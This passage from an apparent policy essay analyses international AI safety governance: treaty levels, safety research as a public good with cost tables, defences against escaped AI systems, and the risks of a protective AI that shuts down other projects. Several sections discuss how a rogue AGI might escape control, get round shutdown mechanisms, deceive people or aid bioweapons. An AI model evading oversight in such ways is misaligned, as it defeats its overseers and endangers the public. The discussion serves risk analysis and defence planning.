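| Proposal | Level | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law and constant communication | 1 | Nobody has to stop |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 1 | Warnings, but no limits |
| White House accord | 1 | Six American companies, with no legal penalties |
| Coalition of democracies | 2, with binding laws in each member country | China stays outside |
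| United Nations body that can restrict systems | 3 | Leading powers may refuse to take part |
| Treaty enforced by devices on chips | 3 | Older chips, hidden flaws and outsiders |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 3 for members, 4 for everyone else | Small hidden clusters and secret research |
| Deterrence by sabotage | 4 | Accidents and hidden projects |

Training the most capable systems takes thousands of rare chips, so only a few countries may have to agree. The American and Chinese governments can already impose rules on companies at home, and together with the countries that supply chips, they could keep most others from catching up. An agreement between them would need strict inspections, as on level 3, but not every state would have to sign it. Level 4 action between states would be reserved for a country that obtained enough chips anyway and refused to stop.

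Neither government has shown that it wants such an agreement, and waiting makes it harder to enforce. If a few dozen ordinary chips eventually became enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors would have to search offices and homes as well as data centres. Restraining everyone who could build one would then require something much closer to Bostrom's universal surveillance.

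## Preventing rogue AGI: safety research and defences that a few can supply

Controls on chips may gain only a few years, but some of the work that could prevent rogue AGI doesn't need everyone's cooperation. One laboratory can discover how to make AI systems safer, and one company can repair software that millions of people use.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask how well the theory of public goods fits AI safety. They classed safety standards as aggregate-effort goods, basic safeguards and monitoring as weakest-link goods, and technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods, but each classification is only partly right.

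### Standards, safeguards and breakthroughs

Blomquist and colleagues compare safety standards with the limits on CFCs, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. They also warn of "regulatory flight", a form of leakage in which developers move to places with weaker rules. The comparison works for everyday harms such as fraud and biased decisions, because every developer that follows a standard prevents some of them, but it doesn't work for loss of control. If nine of ten developers follow a standard and the tenth lets a catastrophic system escape, the world doesn't get nine tenths of the protection. Writing the standard is easier than getting developers to follow it, since agreeing on a common text is mostly a coordination problem.

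The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that safeguards and monitoring should exist wherever people develop or use AI, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. It calls this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. But some countries matter much more than others. A country without large data centres can't train a leading model, so its lack of rules does little harm unless someone there misuses a powerful open-weight model. Where a developer gains by leaving out safeguards, the problem is again mutual restraint, which money and training for regulators can't solve alone.

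Breakthroughs fit the best-shot type most closely, since everyone can learn from one team's success. One of the paper's examples is formal verification, mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. Success with it may be far off. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers today's methods inadequate for language models. Partial methods may work better in combination, so safety research is probably closer to a better-shot good than to a pure best-shot one.

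### Finding a method and using it

The world needs to discover a safety method only once, but the method gives no protection against a developer who doesn't use it. In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them.

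Suppose four companies and a state laboratory are developing AI. Each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of its system, which would cost every one of these developers 1,000 units and the rest of the world far more. Each developer's own risk therefore costs it an average of 20 a year. A new method removes that risk but makes a system perform 10 percent worse, which costs a company 10 a year. In the open market, using the method costs a company another 30, either because it loses customers to rivals or because it misses the chance to win customers from them.

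| Developer | Cost of using the method | Loss it expects to avoid | Uses it unprompted? | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A sells to hospitals, which rarely switch supplier | 10 | 20 | Yes | – |
| Company B competes in the open market | 40 | 20 | No | A penalty above 20 |
| Company C is like B, but thinks the risk is only 0.1 percent | 40 | 1 | No | A penalty above 39 |
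| Company D is like B, but lacks the engineers to install the method | 40 | 20 | No | Technical help and a penalty above 20 |
| The state laboratory is in a race with a foreign rival | 100 | 20 | No | A treaty that also slows the rival, or force |

If only A uses the method, the total risk falls from 9.6 to 7.8 percent a year. B would like it to fall further. Under a rule that binds all four companies, B would lose 10 and avoid an expected loss of about 60, so it may campaign for a law while refusing to act alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which companies sincerely want to put safety first but face pressure from shareholders to cut corners.

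A review summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* considers three remedies for such problems: private markets, self-organisation and government regulation. Markets are enough for A, whose customers stay. Because B gains 20 by breaking a promise that nobody enforces, self-organisation would probably fail here, which leaves regulation.

If all four companies are in one country, its government can close most of the gap with ordinary law. A fine of 40 is enough if inspectors catch every violation, but the fine has to be about 80 if they catch only half. If C is abroad, a level 2 coalition could refuse to buy systems that lack the method, which works if C would lose more than 39 in sales. The state laboratory is harder to regulate. Its government might accept a level 3 treaty with inspections that also cover its rival. If it refuses, only level 4 is left, and the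 total risk stays at 2 percent a year unless the laboratory takes part.

Regulation also has to last. A 2023 American executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety information with the government, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared after a change of administration.

Better research can replace some of this authority. If a later discovery cut every cost in the table to a tenth, using the method would cost B 4 and the state laboratory 10, so both would adopt it without pressure. D would need only technical help. C would still refuse, but a penalty of just over 3, rather than one above 39, would change its decision. Making a known method cheaper may therefore improve safety more than inventing a stronger one that few developers will use.

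### When safer also means more capable

Some safety methods improve performance, so developers adopt them without any pressure. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. But a country that shares such a method also gives its rivals better AI, which Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. For example, research into how a model works inside can help people supervise it and also help them build a more powerful one.

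They divide safety work into areas that researchers can separate from capability and areas that they can't.

| Mostly separable | Closely entangled |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Research on aligning advanced AI with human intentions |
| Testing protocols | Evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response and documentation | Making systems more reliable |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Supervision methods that can keep up with more capable systems |
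| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

Unfortunately, much of what would matter most for controlling an AGI is in the right-hand column. Shutdown mechanisms matter too, but only if the AGI can't get round them.

Whether a leading country shares an entangled method depends on how much it fears an accident and how much it values its lead. Suppose the method would cut the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe from 5 to 1 percent, and the leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Sharing is then worth 4 to the leader. Suppose also that the leader values winning the race at 30 and has an 80 percent chance of winning if it doesn't share. If sharing lowers that chance to 70 percent, the expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain of 4, so the leader shares. If sharing lowers it to 60 percent, the expected loss is 6 and the leader does not share.

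Blomquist and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of a method, or using a trusted intermediary, so that the rival gets most of the safety without the sensitive details. In the example, a partial version that gives the rival half the safety and a quarter of the advantage would bring the leader a benefit of 2 and a loss of 1.5. They also warn about "safety-washing", in which developers present capabilities work as safety work. This makes outsiders less willing to believe that a shared project is really about safety.

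### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rival countries work together on safety. The work may make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They compare four areas of research and find verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong |
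|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computation a training run used | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Governments push for rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared group of chips for safety research | Someone uses the chips to build a harmful system |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | The tests reveal weak points or ways to get more out of a model |

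Evaluations can help make models more dangerous, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full ability. One such method, telling models to think step by step, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a test for that ability to measure progress.

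The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The closest equivalents in AI are methods that are valuable to both sides but reveal little to a rival about the systems they protect.

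This ranking is by risk, not benefit, so the safest research to share isn't necessarily the most useful. Verification research is both relatively safe to share and useful. The treaties in the previous section need inspectors who can check a rival's claims, and a government is more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find weaknesses, to guard against hidden flaws.

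The meeting in Singapore, which included staff of American and Chinese developers, is some evidence that rivals can at least agree on what to study. Participants pointed out that Boeing and Airbus compete but still share safety information, and argued that AI companies could do the same where a safety advance gives little commercial advantage. Their agreement covers research priorities and does not require anyone to adopt the results.

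### A joint safety project

Researchers could also work in one place. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to leading models. The paper's rationale is that safety may be underfunded because it is a public good. The project would publish its safety findings, and its members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

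Those licences would give countries a reason to join a project whose main results they could read for free. Not every country would have to join, so level 2 is enough. Under the proposal, the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups would take the first steps, because countries disagree about how serious the risk is. Countries outside the main rivalries might also take the lead as what Blomquist and colleagues call "safety entrepreneurs", though the countries with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another.

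Access to models would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Researchers may need to look inside the newest systems to learn how to control them, but a company won't readily show its most valuable product to staff from a rival country. The project could start with older models, at the risk of developing methods that fail on newer ones.

One large project is also a risky way to supply a best-shot good. Rival countries share the cost of ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on track to overtake it. A joint safety project would therefore be more useful alongside national and private research than in place of it. Even if it succeeded, it would have the same difficulty as any other discoverer in getting its findings adopted, unless members agreed beforehand to use them.

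### Can defences keep up?

Defences limit the harm done by a developer who ignores the rules, so they are one of the three ways to reduce the number of actors that a restraint must cover. An AI system that escaped human control would still need computers to run on and ways to affect the outside world.

Hardening computers means repairing flaws and limiting what each program and user can do, so that one break-in doesn't spread. A bank that does this protects itself, so it has its own reason to pay. Repairing shared software is closer to a best-shot good, because one company can write the repair for everyone, although every user must install it.

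Detecting an escaped system depends more on the weaker links. Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are and look for unexplained activity, but the system might run on the least careful company's computers. Other companies might still notice its attacks. Protective AI could search for flaws and watch for intruders all day, and do both faster than people. One developer could in principle supply it to the whole world.

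Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own code before releasing it, they usually have more computing power, and developers can give them new models before anyone else. Participants in the Singapore meeting reported that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software more than tenfold. This helps if defenders find the flaws first and repair them quickly.

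The repairs may be too slow, however. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best models, defenders with early access have four months to find and fix new flaws. If fixes take six months to reach most users, attackers with an open-weight model have two months to exploit the flaws that remain. Attackers also need only one way in. If each of a company's 1,000 computers has a 99.9 percent chance of being up to date, the chance that all of them are is only 37 percent.

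One break-in isn't a catastrophe, though. If a system had to get past five independent barriers, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping it, it would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. Its chance of success would be much higher if one undiscovered flaw opened all five. A very capable system could also avoid computer defences by deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon, so defenders would have to protect much more than software.

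How far defences can replace restraint depends partly on the number of developers. If five developers each have a 2 percent yearly chance of losing control of a system, defences that stop 90 percent of escaped systems cut the total yearly risk from 9.6 to 1 percent. With fifty such developers and the same defences, the risk is 9.5 percent. The 90 percent figure is an optimistic guess, and the defences would be least reliable against the most capable systems.

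Good defences could therefore make safety depend much less on restraint, as long as escaped systems are weaker than the defenders' own AI. They might not do so against a system far ahead of all others. Either way, they are worth building early, partly because they also protect against criminals. The participants in Singapore, who had seen attempts to prevent harm fail repeatedly over the previous year, made society's ability to withstand failures and misuse a separate research priority.

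### When the protector can stop everyone

A protective AI that only repairs software and blocks attacks on its users doesn't need anyone else to obey it. Its owner might go further and use it to break into other developers' computers and shut down any project it judged to be dangerous. If this worked, one state or company could protect the whole world even if most governments refused to cooperate.

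Such protection would be a best-shot good, but it would also give its one supplier level 4 authority, even if no treaty or law had granted it. Diverting an asteroid also needs only one supplier but involves little control over other people, whereas stopping every dangerous AI project means controlling what they may build. The number of suppliers a good needs is therefore a poor guide to how much power the supplier will have over everyone else.

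The owner would have to find every project, enter it and decide whether it was dangerous. As with Bostrom's surveillance of everyone, even an accurate system would flag many innocent targets. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless projects, it would stop 100 of them. The people running those projects could appeal only if the protector allowed it. A company that owned the system could also shut down its competitors and claim it was doing so for safety.

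Other states could foresee all this while the protective AI was still being developed. They might try to sabotage it or rush to build their own, which would make an accident more likely. The protective AI would have to be extremely capable and reliably under human control. If its developer wrongly believed it was under control, it would itself be a rogue AGI. If its owner's power became general and secure, the owner would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

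Joint control could reduce the danger of abuse. Several states could own the system together, limit it to narrowly defined projects and let an independent court review its decisions. But a veto for each owner would let it protect its own dangerous projects, and a powerful state might not join without one. The World Internet Conference wants a mechanism through which countries could jointly suspend hazardous research, cut off its funding or halt a deployment in an emergency. Joint action would be more legitimate than one company acting alone, but probably slower, and a major power could still refuse to comply.

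It may be better to separate the defensive and offensive uses of protective AI from the start. A system that defends computers could be available to everyone, while any power to attack other people's projects would need separate authorisation and strict limits. This separation may be hard to maintain, because an AI that is good at finding flaws can use that skill to attack systems as well as repair them.

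### Who decides and who pays?

Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good, and so a duty of the whole world, can weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states with the most power to act. They also cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who object when treaties give countries that did little to cause a problem the same duties as countries that did more. One answer is to assign duties according to what each actor can do. The World Internet Conference would make leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of the most advanced models and give people affected by those models a right to supervise the process.

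Poorer countries may also worry that safety rules will slow their development, as they did when rich countries asked them to limit emissions. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every economy richer. Blomquist and colleagues don't think poorer countries can accept that promise instead of a fair share now, since countries left out at the beginning may lose both the early benefits and a say in later rules. I expect the burden on poorer countries to depend heavily on the rule.

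A limit on only the largest training runs does little harm to countries that can't afford them, but a strict limit on chips could hold back ordinary uses such as medical research. Subsidised access to computing power could offset some of that harm. The World Internet Conference reports that AI chips already cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income, as they cost rich countries.

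Companies object that they may do less safety research if they must pay for it themselves but share every advance. Governments can address this by funding the research or buying the rights to useful methods, as they can with medicines.

Few countries have a say in how AI is governed. The World Internet Conference cites United Nations figures showing that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major initiatives on governing AI, and 118 took part in none. The Conference proposes a platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. Its account of what is fair isn't neutral, since Chinese institutions supplied most of its writing group and it criticises export controls, but the imbalance in participation is real.

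Most of the missing countries couldn't build a dangerous system, but they have a strong claim to a say over protective AI that could act inside their borders. They could reasonably ask to help set its limits and to be compensated if it shuts down a harmless project.
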